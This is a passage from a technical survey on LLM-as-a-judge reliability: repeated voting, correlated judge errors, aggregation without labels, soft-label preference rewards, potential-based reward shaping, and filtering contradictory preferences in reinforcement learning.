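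The experiment compares verdicts with the judge's own majority verdict, so the curve shows how fast a judge converges on its usual verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. Yagubyan later treats a match as a correct verdict, and estimates that a benchmark of 100 questions would contain about 14 incorrect outcomes with one vote and 5 with eleven. These figures estimate how many outcomes would differ from the judge's usual verdict, and the number of incorrect outcomes could be higher or lower.

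Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared votes with human labels in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*. They collected 2,458 cases in which a judge decides whether a long piece of AI work meets one written requirement. The work was either a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens, or the full record of a coding agent's session, averaging 49,400. On a fifth of the cases, they had six models vote repeatedly at temperature 1. The gains were modest on research reports and larger on coding sessions. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes, which they suggest as a starting point.

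Their curves flatten but do not show the later decline seen in the table above. One explanation is that the judges' persistent errors were already close to unanimous, so voting could not make them worse. Two common mistakes found by manual inspection would fit this explanation. Judges accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement, or they added conditions that the requirement did not contain.

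A few votes also worked best in a smaller experiment. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a judge decide whether a speech transcript preserved the meaning of the reference text, and compared its verdicts with human ratings of 120 utterances. The correlation was 0.854 with one round of judging and 0.863 with a majority vote over three rounds. Five and seven rounds did worse overall than three. These differences are too small to establish that three is best, because the correlation on a single set of 40 utterances had a standard deviation of 0.025 to 0.029 over five repeats of the whole procedure.

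The outcome of repeated voting also depends on how each round is designed. Jiang and colleagues called the judge twice per round, swapping the order of the two texts, and counted the transcript as faithful only if both calls judged it faithful. This reduces false positives but increases false negatives. If a faithful transcript passes each call with probability 0.7, and the calls are independent, it passes a round with probability 0.7² = 0.49. With enough votes, a majority of single calls would almost always accept that transcript, while a majority of these stricter rounds would slowly converge on rejecting it.

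### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Some judges score the same answer so consistently that repeated voting removes almost nothing. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
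| Answers with the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score relative to the human average | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

LLaMA-3-8B repeated its own scores more often, yet it was further from the human scores on both measures. Its three scores for an answer had an average standard deviation of 0.28 points, so a hundred more calls could hardly change its correlation with the human scores. Subtracting 23 points from every score would remove its leniency on average but would not change the correlation, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't affect it.

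The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is unusually high for ratings of open-ended answers, so disagreement among them is not the explanation. The judges' correlation with the human scores varied greatly with the kind of question. Both judges did best on factual questions, at 0.592 and 0.678. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.506, while LLaMA-3-8B's scores were almost unrelated to the human ones, at 0.026.

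The answers came from GPT-2, a very small and outdated model, and stronger judges would probably agree with people more closely. Tiwari does not report the judges' temperature, and a low setting would explain much of the repetition. These limitations do not weaken the basic point, because the same scores show both the low correlations and the near-perfect repetition.

The two judges agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.531) more than either agreed with people. If both judges' scores reflected the quality that people see and their errors were independent, a correlation that high would be very unlikely. After controlling for the human scores, the partial correlation between the judges is still about 0.48. Most of their agreement therefore concerns something other than what the nine people were rating, and a developer who took agreement between judges as proof of quality would have been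 misled.

### Panels of different judges

Asking several models is still better than asking one model several times if the models fail on different items. Yagubyan found that his two judges' 50-call majorities matched on only 22 of 29 questions. On three of the other seven, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner, and on four they picked opposite winners. On one question, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times, and GPT-4.1-mini gave the opposite verdict 45 times. If one answer to that question is better, one judge has a persistent error that only an outside opinion could reveal.

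How much a panel helps depends on how strongly its members' errors go together. Suppose k judges each make errors with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

variance of the mean = (s²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For independent judges, ρ is 0 and the variance is s²/k. A correlated panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller panel of independent judges:

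effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As the number of judges k grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. If ρ is 0.5, even a very large panel is equivalent to no more than two independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation on a labelling task with known answers and found an average of 0.391 between pairs of judges. At that correlation, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and a hundred would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were right on 290 items (29%) and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. In about half of the 51, the judges had chosen the label "contradiction".

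The correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. By the same formula, the least correlated pair is worth 1.72 independent votes and the most correlated pair 1.25. Two well-chosen judges can therefore give most of the precision of all nine, if both are accurate.

Peng and colleagues report more hopeful results for recent frontier models. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions, where GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Peng and colleagues call the overlap surprisingly low, but it is well above what independent errors would produce. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, then judges with these accuracies would overlap by chance on about 4% of errors for research reports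 and 7% for coding sessions. The observed figures would then correspond to an error correlation of roughly 0.2, and a panel of three would be worth about two independent votes.

### What a correlation between errors can mean

Judges' errors can be correlated because the judges share a misconception or because some items are harder than others. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) applies the same formula to a rule-based checker of mathematics answers. Xin had a small model answer each of about 25,000 problems eight times. The checker's errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.530, so eight checks gave only as much information as 1.70 independent ones. Averaging over a GRPO group therefore cancels much less of the checker's error than the group's size suggests. But Xin cautions that pooling easy and hard problems would create a correlation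 even if the checker's errors on any one problem were independent.

The judge in the earlier table behaves this way. Its calls on any one item are independent, but across all items the errors of two calls have a correlation of 0.34, because both are likely to fail on the harder fifth of items. Five calls give 2.1 effective votes, and adding more calls never gives more than three.

The effective number of votes indicates how precisely a panel measures an average, but is less informative about whether the majority is right. Suppose each call is right with probability 0.95 on half the items and 0.55 on the other half. The errors have a correlation of 0.21, which caps the panel at 4.7 effective votes, but the majority vote of a large enough panel would still be right on every item because each call is more likely to be right than wrong. The 51 items that all nine judges got wrong are more direct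 evidence of a limit, since no way of counting those votes could recover the right label.

### Estimating each judge's reliability without labels

A simple majority gives a careless judge the same weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight several observers by their accuracy without knowing the right answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, it gives each judge an unknown false-positive rate and false-negative rate, and alternates between two steps:

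1. Using the current estimates of the error rates, calculate the probability that each output is right.
2. Treating those probabilities as provisional labels, recalculate each judge's error rates.

The procedure starts with the majority-vote labels and repeats its steps until the estimates stop changing. The first step multiplies the odds that an output is right by one factor for each judge. That factor is the probability of the judge's verdict if the output is right, divided by its probability if the output is wrong.

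For example, suppose judge X is correct 90% of the time on right and wrong outputs alike, judges Y and Z are each correct 60% of the time, and half of all outputs are right. If X passes an output and the other two fail it, a majority vote fails it. But the odds that the output is right are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4, a probability of 80%, so a weighted vote passes it.

The error rates can come from unlabelled data because accurate judges agree with others more often. If errors are independent, X agrees with Y on 58% of outputs and with Z on 58%, while Y and Z agree with each other on 52%. Write a for twice a judge's accuracy minus one, and c for twice a pair's agreement rate minus one. In this balanced case, c for any pair is the product of the two judges' values of a, so

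a(X)² = c(XY) × c(XZ) / c(YZ) = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

This gives a(X) = 0.8, an accuracy of 90%. (The method has to assume that most judges do better than chance, since the same agreement rates would arise if every judge were equally wrong instead of right.)

The product rule holds only if, once the true answer is fixed, one judge's error doesn't change the probability of another's. Suppose Y and Z are two versions of the same model. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they share many mistakes and agree on 80% of outputs. The value of c(YZ) is now 0.6, and the calculation puts X's accuracy at 60% and that of Y and Z at 89%. This happens because the calculation counts the errors Y and Z share as evidence of their accuracy. When X passes an output and the other two fail it, the method now puts the probability that the output is right at 2%, but the true figure is 84%. A simple majority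 vote would make the same wrong decision, but it would not assign that decision a 98% probability of being correct.

*CARE* (2026), short for confounder-aware aggregation, addresses this failure. A confounder here is a feature other than quality that moves several judges' scores together, such as the length or style of an answer. In a simplified version of the idea, each score has three sources:

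score from judge j = a(j) × quality + b(j) × confounder + the judge's own error

Dawid and Skene's method has no term for hidden confounders, the influences other than quality that judges share, so it counts whatever the judges share as truth. *CARE* estimates these confounders along with hidden quality, then compares the confounders with measurable features to see what they represent. It reports more accurate combined scores than majority voting, plain averaging and two related methods that also weight labellers without ground truth. A developer can also add simple programs as judges, even heavily biased ones, because the model accounts for their bias explicitly.

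Modelling confounders cannot separate quality from length if every judge rewards the two in the same ratio, because b(j), the weight on length, is then a fixed multiple of a(j), the weight on quality. Separating them requires either some human labels or a judge that responds to length differently, such as a program that counts words.

### Asking again or asking about something new

Five calls on one item use the same budget as one call on each of five items. If the aim is to estimate an average, such as how well one model performs overall, new items win. With N calls in total and k calls per item, the average has a variance of

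(k × T + E) / N

where T and E are the lasting and fresh variances from the Spearman-Brown formula. The smallest possible k, which is 1, gives the smallest variance. With the figures that del Campo and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 plans scored once each give an average with half the standard error of 20 plans scored five times each. Their main experiment did score 100 plans per model once each, which was the right choice for comparing averages.

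This assumes that new items cost nothing beyond the judge's call. A coding agent may work for an hour to produce one session that a judge reads in a minute. In that case, the best number of calls per item is

k = √((E/T) × (cost of a new item / cost of a call))

If a new plan costs 20 times as much as a call, Gemini's figures give k = 2.6, so two or three calls per plan make the best use of the money. If they cost the same, k is below 1 and a single call is best.

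Training labels follow a similar pattern. Suppose a learner must detect from pass-or-fail labels that a small feature of a summary, such as an added date, makes it slightly more likely to be right. If each label is correct with probability p regardless of the feature, the learner needs about 1/(2p − 1)² times as many labels as it would if they were all correct. At p = 0.6, that is 25 times as many. A majority vote of five raises p to 0.683 and lowers the multiple to 7.5, but each label then takes five calls instead of one, so the learner needs about 37 calls to match each perfect label, up from 25. A learner that can average over many items therefore learns more from the same number of calls when each call judges a new item, provided that new items are easy to produce.

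Repeated calls make more sense when a single verdict matters, such as when a developer decides whether a model is safe to release, or when the supply of items is fixed. Even then, the developer can often skip the last one or two of five planned calls, because three matching verdicts settle the majority. For the judge in the earlier table, stopping after three matching verdicts would take an average of 3.4 calls per item and give the same results as making all five.

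Yagubyan recommends a more elaborate version, with 5 to 10 calls on every question and then 20 to 50 on those that remain close. Most of the calls then go to questions where the two answers may be equally good, and where even 50 calls often fail to show which one the judge prefers. This is hard to justify for training data, because a developer could use the same calls on clearer pairs.

Putting several questions into one call also saves money, but it can reduce accuracy. When Peng and colleagues had judges check four or five requirements at once against a coding session, every model they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten percentage points. On research reports, the changes in accuracy were small, with some increases and some decreases.

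New items can also average out some persistent errors. If a judge misreads "eleven councillors" in one summary and an unusual place name in another, more calls on either summary will not help. Across thousands of summaries, though, such mistakes err in different directions and partly cancel. A judge that always prefers longer summaries makes the same mistake on new items as on old ones, so neither more calls nor more items will remove it.

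## Turning disagreement into a weak reward: soft labels and potential differences

A majority vote turns a 3–2 split and a 5–0 result into the same label. Lin and colleagues instead use the split to set the size of the reward. The policy gets a large reward or penalty when the judge's answers agree, and almost none when they contradict each other. This suits tasks in which an agent takes many small steps towards a goal, because one step without a reward does little harm if the steps around it have one.

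### From repeated rankings to a reward

The procedure starts with pairs of consecutive states. In a maze, a state is the layout at one moment (where the agent, keys and doors are), and two states are consecutive if a single action leads from one to the other. Lin and colleagues draw such pairs at random, describe both states to an LLM in words, and ask whether the move between them is good. They repeat the question and record the confidence c, the share of answers that rank the later state higher. If four of five answers rank it higher, c is 0.8.

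They then train a network that gives every state s a score, σ(s). Let d be the later state's score minus the earlier one's. The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that the later state wins at sigmoid(d), and the loss for the pair is

loss = −c × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − c) × log sigmoid(−d)

A target such as 0.8, in place of a plain yes or no, is a *soft label*. Lin and colleagues show that the loss with a soft label equals the ordinary preference loss averaged over the separate answers, so a developer can use soft labels without new software by leaving all five answers in the training set instead of replacing them with the majority answer.

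For one pair taken alone, the best gap follows from the slope of the loss:

slope = −c × (1 − sigmoid(d)) + (1 − c) × sigmoid(d) = sigmoid(d) − c

The slope is negative while sigmoid(d) is below c and positive once it is above c, so the loss has a single lowest point, where sigmoid(d) = c. Solving for d gives

d = log(c / (1 − c))

| Answers ranking the later state higher | Confidence c | Best score gap d |
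|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | no finite value |

When all the answers agree, the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the two scores. This loss keeps falling as d grows, so the gap widens until training ends or the network reaches its limits. Lin and colleagues prove that the two scores converge when the answers are evenly split. They also call the gap proportional to the confidence, which is not quite right, because raising the confidence from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the gap, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40.

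Finally, they train the policy and reward each step with the change in score:

r = σ(s_t) − σ(s_{t−1})

A step on which the judge splits evenly therefore earns no reward if its pair is scored alone. In practice, each state belongs to several pairs, so the gaps between scores must be consistent. Suppose four cells A, B, C and D form a square. The judge labels each of the steps from A to B, B to C and C to D as progress with a confidence of 0.8, but splits evenly on whether D is better than A. Scored separately, the pairs would have three gaps of 1.39 and one of zero, but the gap from A to D must equal the sum of the other three. The scores that minimise the total loss have gaps of 0.32 between neighbours along the path and 0.95 between A and D, so the step from A to D earns the largest reward of the four even though the judge split evenly on it.

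The confidence c is also only an estimate. With a single call, c is always 0 or 1, so the label cannot reflect any doubt. With five calls, a judge guessing at random will still be unanimous 6% of the time and split 4–1 another 31% of the time.

### Why the score itself is a poor reward

Usually, the agent's reward is the score of the state it reaches, which Lin and colleagues call the direct reward. For example, a corridor might have three cells and a goal, with cell 1 scoring 0.

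| Step | Confidence | Score difference | Direct reward | Direct reward after adding 10 to every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 11.39 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.39 | 11.39 |
| Cell 3 to goal | 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.58 | 13.58 |

The judge could not tell whether the middle step was progress. The score difference gives no reward for it, but the direct reward is as large as for the first step, and the agent would receive the same amount again for stepping back. That amount is also arbitrary, because the last two columns fit the judge's answers equally well.

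With direct rewards, an agent can earn 1.39 on every step by moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3, which soon adds up to more than the 3.58 it would get for finishing. Using score differences as rewards removes this incentive, because the rewards for a step forward and a step back cancel.

Developers usually handle this by rescaling the scores and subtracting a fixed penalty per step, both of which need tuning. Lin and colleagues tried several penalties in a maze with one locked door, using a score network trained on correct rankings. With many of the penalties, the policy trained on direct rewards never learned the task, while the policy trained on score differences was much less sensitive to the choice of penalty. They still applied a step penalty to both methods in five of their six main test environments, so using score differences reduces the tuning but doesn't eliminate it.

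### What potential-based shaping guarantees

The score difference resembles an older technique. *Shaping* means adding extra rewards to a task to guide the learner, and it can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified which extra rewards are safe. A developer may choose any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and add

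F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the task's own reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes a reward t steps away worth γ^t as much as an immediate one. The theorem says that the policies that were best before the addition are still the best ones afterwards, however poor the potential. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it, no other reward for moving between states is safe in every task, apart from rescaling the original reward.

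The proof takes one line. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the developer sets the potential of final states to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts from s₀ loses the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

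The guarantee protects a task reward that already exists, and Lin and colleagues use the score difference as the judge's whole contribution, with no task reward underneath. Applied to a task reward of zero, the theorem says only that all policies were equally good before and still are. A policy can learn from their reward precisely because it departs from the theorem's form. It leaves out γ, so it equals

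[γσ(s_t) − σ(s_{t−1})] + (1 − γ) × σ(s_t)

The bracket is a proper shaping term that adds the same constant for every policy, so policies differ only in the remainder, which is a scaled-down direct reward. Score differences and direct rewards therefore have the same best policies in a task that never ends. If the task ends, score differences are worth as much in total as a direct reward that continued to be given for the final state forever, so the agent gains nothing by delaying the goal. Using score differences can make learning faster and steadier, but if the judge consistently gives the wrong state the highest score, the best policy under that reward is to go to that state.

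Müller and Kudenko (2026) raise this objection in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, noting that the method of Lin and colleagues can learn sub-optimal policies. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explicitly does not claim the guarantee for its own LLM-written rewards, partly because they lack the discount factor.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that even with proper shaping, a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering the agent away from the places it needs to explore. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example from a maze with lava. The potential is −1 at the start, rises towards 0 near the goal, and is 0 wherever an episode ends, including in the lava. An agent that steps into lava halfway to the goal therefore goes from a potential of −0.5 to 0 and collects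 a bonus of 0.5. The best long-run policy still avoids lava, but the paper predicts that the agent will die more often early in training, while its policy is close to random.

### Results with 2024 models

Lin and colleagues tested their reward in three mazes with zero, one and two locked doors (NoLock, Lock and MultiLock). The agent has to fetch a key for each locked door. They also tested it on three simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark: a cart that balances a pole (Inverted Pendulum), an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and a one-legged hopper (Hopper). They trained five policies in each condition with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

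The judges were four models available in 2024. A program could compute the correct ranking in the mazes, so Lin and colleagues measured the accuracy of both the LLM's rankings and the score network trained on them, using 1,000 pairs per maze.

| Judge | NoLock: rankings → scores | Lock: rankings → scores | MultiLock: rankings → scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.66 |
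| Mixtral | 0.76 → 0.89 | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.90 → 0.96 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

The score network was more accurate than its training labels in all nine cases that did not involve GPT-4, probably because it can't memorise each label separately. It has to give similar states similar scores, so scattered labelling mistakes about those states partly cancel.

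With one answer per pair, policies trained on score differences learned fastest and reached the highest return when the rankings came from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B. With Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, every policy trained on their rankings failed in both mazes with locked doors, whichever form of reward it used. When Mixtral ranked each pair five times, policies trained on the resulting score differences learned faster and reached higher returns than those trained on one answer or on direct rewards, and the gain was largest in Lock. But Lin and colleagues report this comparison only for NoLock, Lock, Inverted Pendulum and Reacher, omitting both MultiLock, the hardest maze, and Hopper, where their method had done badly.

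In Hopper, direct rewards beat score differences when the judge was Mixtral or Llama-3 8B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to their prompt, which asked the judge to compare the hopper's speed in two consecutive states. The weaker models then favoured moving ever faster over simply moving forward. This may explain why those policies were poor, but not why direct rewards did better, since both forms of reward used the same rankings. Another possible cause is that hopping well means maintaining a good state. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* illustrates for robot locomotion that a direct reward depends on how good the current state is, while a potential-based one rewards improvement. A hopper that has reached a good speed and holds it earns almost nothing from score differences.

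Lin and colleagues also made artificial rankings for MultiLock by randomly flipping a fixed share of the correct ones. When the rankings were 60% accurate, barely better than guessing, policies trained on one answer per pair received no reward, but with ten answers per pair, average returns came close to the optimum. This can work because ten independent answers that are each right 60% of the time will favour the right state for 63% of pairs, tie for 20% and favour the wrong state for 17%. Ties give no reward, and most of the wrong majorities are 6–4 splits, which give only a small penalty or reward.

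Ten answers per pair also means ten times as many labels. The experiment did not include a policy trained on ten times as many different pairs with one answer each, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from repetition.

### When the judge is sure and wrong

The artificial errors were independent across answers, which is the most favourable case for this method. A real LLM judge may repeat its mistake. In a maze with a locked door, for example, it might judge progress by straight-line distance to the goal. It would then rate every step back towards the key as a bad move on each of ten calls.

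Soft labels increase the penalty for such errors. If the judge is wrong on 95% of calls about a step, the score gap is log(0.05/0.95), or −2.94. If it is right on 60% of calls, the gap is only 0.41, so one confident mistake outweighs seven of these correct but weak rewards. If the judge is wrong on every call, the loss keeps increasing the penalty throughout training.

The method works to the extent that a judge is less consistent when it is wrong. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that treats consistency as a sign of certainty, but their accuracy figures don't separate unanimous rankings from split ones, so the figures don't show how often the judges were unanimous and wrong. They did confirm that the network responds to doubt as intended. When they set the confidence to 0.5 for every pair in MultiLock, all positions got the same score. When they set it to 0.5 in only one area, the scores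 outside that area still rose along the correct route. Because the researchers chose these confidences themselves, the test doesn't show where a real judge would be in doubt.

A developer can also accidentally defeat the method by sampling answers at temperature 0. Repeated answers then mostly match, so nearly every confidence is 0 or 1 and each mistake gets full weight.

### Several agents, each with its own ranking

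Sometimes the LLM judge contradicts itself because the question has no good answer. Suppose two agents work as a team, and one makes a useful move while the other makes a bad one at the same time. The judge may give different answers when asked repeatedly whether the team is now better off. The score difference will then be near zero, and neither agent will learn from its move.

In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask the LLM about each agent separately and tell it to assume that the teammates will act as well as possible. The LLM then clearly approves the useful move and rejects the bad one. Each agent has its own scores and earns the difference between them, or zero if it stays still. Agents with identical roles can share one score network.

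Lin's (2025) master's thesis, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, reports results for three team tasks, with three training runs per condition. In one task, two agents must each trigger a switch to open a door. The agents learned to do this about as well as possible within 250,000 steps with one answer per pair from GPT-4o, but failed with Llama 3.1 8B. With a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, they learned slowly from one answer per pair but reached the best possible return with two.

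A majority vote can't make use of a second answer, since two votes either agree or tie, but soft labels can, because they give a tie a confidence of exactly 0.5. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, both answers are right for 64% of pairs, they disagree and cancel out for 32%, and both are wrong for 4%. The second call thus cuts the share of wrongly labelled pairs from 20% to 4%, but leaves about a third of the pairs without a signal.

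Lin tested four answers per pair only on artificial rankings with random errors. At 80% accuracy, using four answers raised the returns in the switch task to the optimum. At 70%, where one answer per pair had failed, using four produced some useful policies.

The thesis also describes a persistent error made by people. In another task, one agent clears rubble while the other rescues victims. Agents trained on a rule written by humans learned slightly more slowly than agents trained on GPT-4o's rankings. Under the rule, the first agent always had to clear rubble that blocked a path before any other rubble, even when it was already standing beside harmless rubble and would have to come back for it later. Because a fixed rule always gives the same answer, this bad guidance still had a confidence of 1.

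### Adding the judge's scores to a real task reward

Müller and Kudenko restore the guarantee that is lost when the score difference is the only reward. Their robots receive a reward of 1 at each time step when the target object, such as a button or an oven knob, is where it should be, and 0 otherwise. That reward is correct, but a robot may never reach the goal by chance and so never receive it. They therefore add a proper shaping term, with γ and zero potential in final states. The scores come from a vision language model, which takes images as well as text and picks which of two camera images is closer to the goal.

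Their potential is 0.9 × sigmoid(score), so it always lies between 0 and 0.9, and no single step can gain or lose more than 0.9 however far apart the raw scores are. This limits the damage from a confident mistake. They also draw the images from the robot's own experience and keep retraining the potential as the robot learns. Lin and colleagues had to assume they could sample pairs of states from anywhere in the environment, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

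The judges were small and often wrong. For each task, Müller and Kudenko showed them all 10,000 ordered pairs of 100 images. A judge that always picked the same side would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | Qwen3-VL 8B | 75.3% |
| Stove burner | Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.2% |
| Light switch | Qwen3-VL 8B | 60.4% |
| Button | Ovis2 16B | 59.4% |
| Window | Ovis2 16B | 54.7% |
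| Door | Ovis2 16B | 48.5% |
| Drawer | Ovis2 16B | 47.7% |

Shaping sped up learning on the first five tasks compared with the task reward alone. Müller and Kudenko also tried adding the learned scores directly to the task reward. This did about as well as shaping on the microwave and the window, but held back learning on the button, burner and light switch, where wrong labels created incentives that competed with the task.

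Ovis2's errors were largely a persistent bias toward the second image, which it chose in 81% of comparisons on the button task and even more often on the other three. The button figures imply that it was right about 90% of the time when the better image came second and about 29% when it came first. If the better image had always come first, the learned scores would have ranked the worse image higher. Because the order was random, most of the bias became contradictory labels, which cancel in the loss. This left an average confidence of about 0.59 in the better image, a weak signal in the right direction. The bias of an LLM that calls every move in a maze good would cancel in the same way, provided the data include both the step and its reverse.

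To test the guarantee, Müller and Kudenko replaced the judge on the door task with a program that gave the wrong answer at a chosen rate, and trained 20 policies at each rate. Labels helped even when only 60% of them were right. When every label was wrong, the robots started more slowly than those trained on the task reward alone, but they still learned the task and eventually did better. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected shaping may lead a robot to explore more. If so, the slight gains on the door and drawer tasks with the real judge, whose labels were no better than chance, are not evidence that those labels were useful.

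The guarantee requires a correct task reward, even if the agent rarely receives it. If the task is to open a door, a developer can compute that reward by checking whether the door is open, but if the task is to write an essay, the judge's opinion is often the only signal available. In that case, there is no trustworthy reward for the shaping term to preserve.

### Whole responses instead of steps

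Language models can also be rewarded in steps, by treating the prompt plus the text so far as a state and each new token as an action. If each token's reward is the change in score, and these rewards are added without discounting, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score of the finished response minus that of the prompt. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses this to justify scoring only complete responses when training a model with GRPO, which gives each response a single overall reward. Under GRPO, rewarding the score difference is equivalent to rewarding the score directly.

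Soft labels can still help there, because a reward model trained on split verdicts gives nearly equal scores to two responses that the judge cannot tell apart. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect, just as it doesn't change the differences between scores in a maze.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can remove the effect of the judge's uncertainty. If two responses score 0.1 and −0.1, meaning that the judge prefers the first on about 55% of calls, their advantages are +1 and −1. Two responses that score 2 and −2, for a preference of 98%, get the same advantages. A developer who wants uncertainty to weaken the update has to leave out the division or drop groups whose scores are close together.

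## Dropping or re-weighting contradictory preferences

With soft labels, a developer keeps every pair, and the judge's disagreement shrinks the score gap. A developer can also discard the pairs on which the judge contradicts itself, or keep them and change how much each label affects the learner.

### Asking again in the reverse order

The simplest filter has a judge compare two outputs twice, with their order reversed the second time, and keeps the pair only if the judge picks the same output both times. If a judge always picks the output shown first, the filter removes all its labels.

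*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this check in RL-SaLLM-F, a method for training simulated robot arms. GPT-4o-mini reads two short stretches of the arm's movement as lists of coordinates and picks the one that better serves the task. Tu and colleagues measured the model's accuracy against a program that compares the true task rewards.

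| Task | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, kept pairs | Pairs discarded | Pairs wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 63.1% | 72.3% | 36.7% | 17.5% |
| Door Open | 60.1% | 65.2% | 37.9% | 21.6% |
| Door Unlock | 66.3% | 71.7% | 34.1% | 18.7% |
| Handle Pull | 61.1% | 67.7% | 37.4% | 20.2% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, and the figures without the check come from separate training runs. The check raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and removed more than a third of the pairs. Many errors remained because the judge was wrong in both orders on about a fifth of all pairs. If two calls with 61.1% accuracy were independent, both would be wrong on only 15% of Handle Pull pairs, so some errors persist when the order changes.

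The check alone was also not enough to train a good policy. On Button Press, an existing algorithm learned little from single GPT-4o-mini answers, 58.2% of which were correct. Adding the check raised accuracy to 64.8% and improved the policy, but the arm still failed the task. RL-SaLLM-F succeeded after Tu and colleagues also had the model write an improved version of the better movement, which they added to the data as the winner of a new pair. In ablation tests, removing these imagined movements hurt performance much more than removing the check.

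### A label of one half or no label

Tu and colleagues considered keeping the contradictory pairs with a label of one half. They report that this harmed the reward model and that discarding the pairs worked better, although the paper's main text gives no figures for the comparison. Early in training the arm does almost everything badly, so many pairs show two failures that differ only slightly. A label of one half trains the reward model to score both equally, even if one is better and the judge failed to detect the difference.

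A simple calculation shows how the two choices differ. Suppose each call favours the better output with probability p, and the two calls are independent. If split pairs get a label of one half, the average label over many similar pairs is

p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p

and the reward model learns a score gap of log(p/(1 − p)). If the developer discards the split pairs, the share of correct labels among the rest is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which gives a gap of 2 × log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.64 the gaps are 0.58 and 1.15. Both methods favour the same output, but discarding doubles the gap. Half labels therefore flatten the reward without reversing it, which can be a serious problem when a third of the pairs are split and the true differences are already small.

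The doubled gap also overstates how sure the judge was, and the filtered data contain too few close pairs. Discarding can leave whole regions without labels. In the mazes of Lin and colleagues, the score network would then fill in a value from similar states, and that value might be wrong. Half labels are better when the outputs are about equal, and discarding is better when the judge misses real differences that other pairs can reveal.

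A judge can also give "no preference" as its answer. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 compare messages from the dungeon-exploration computer game NetHack and allowed it to choose neither. They gave such answers a label of one half, so the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible winners. They automatically gave the same label to pairs of identical messages, which made up roughly 5% to 10% of all pairs. If a program could not find a verdict in the judge's reply, they asked once more and dropped the pair if that failed too.

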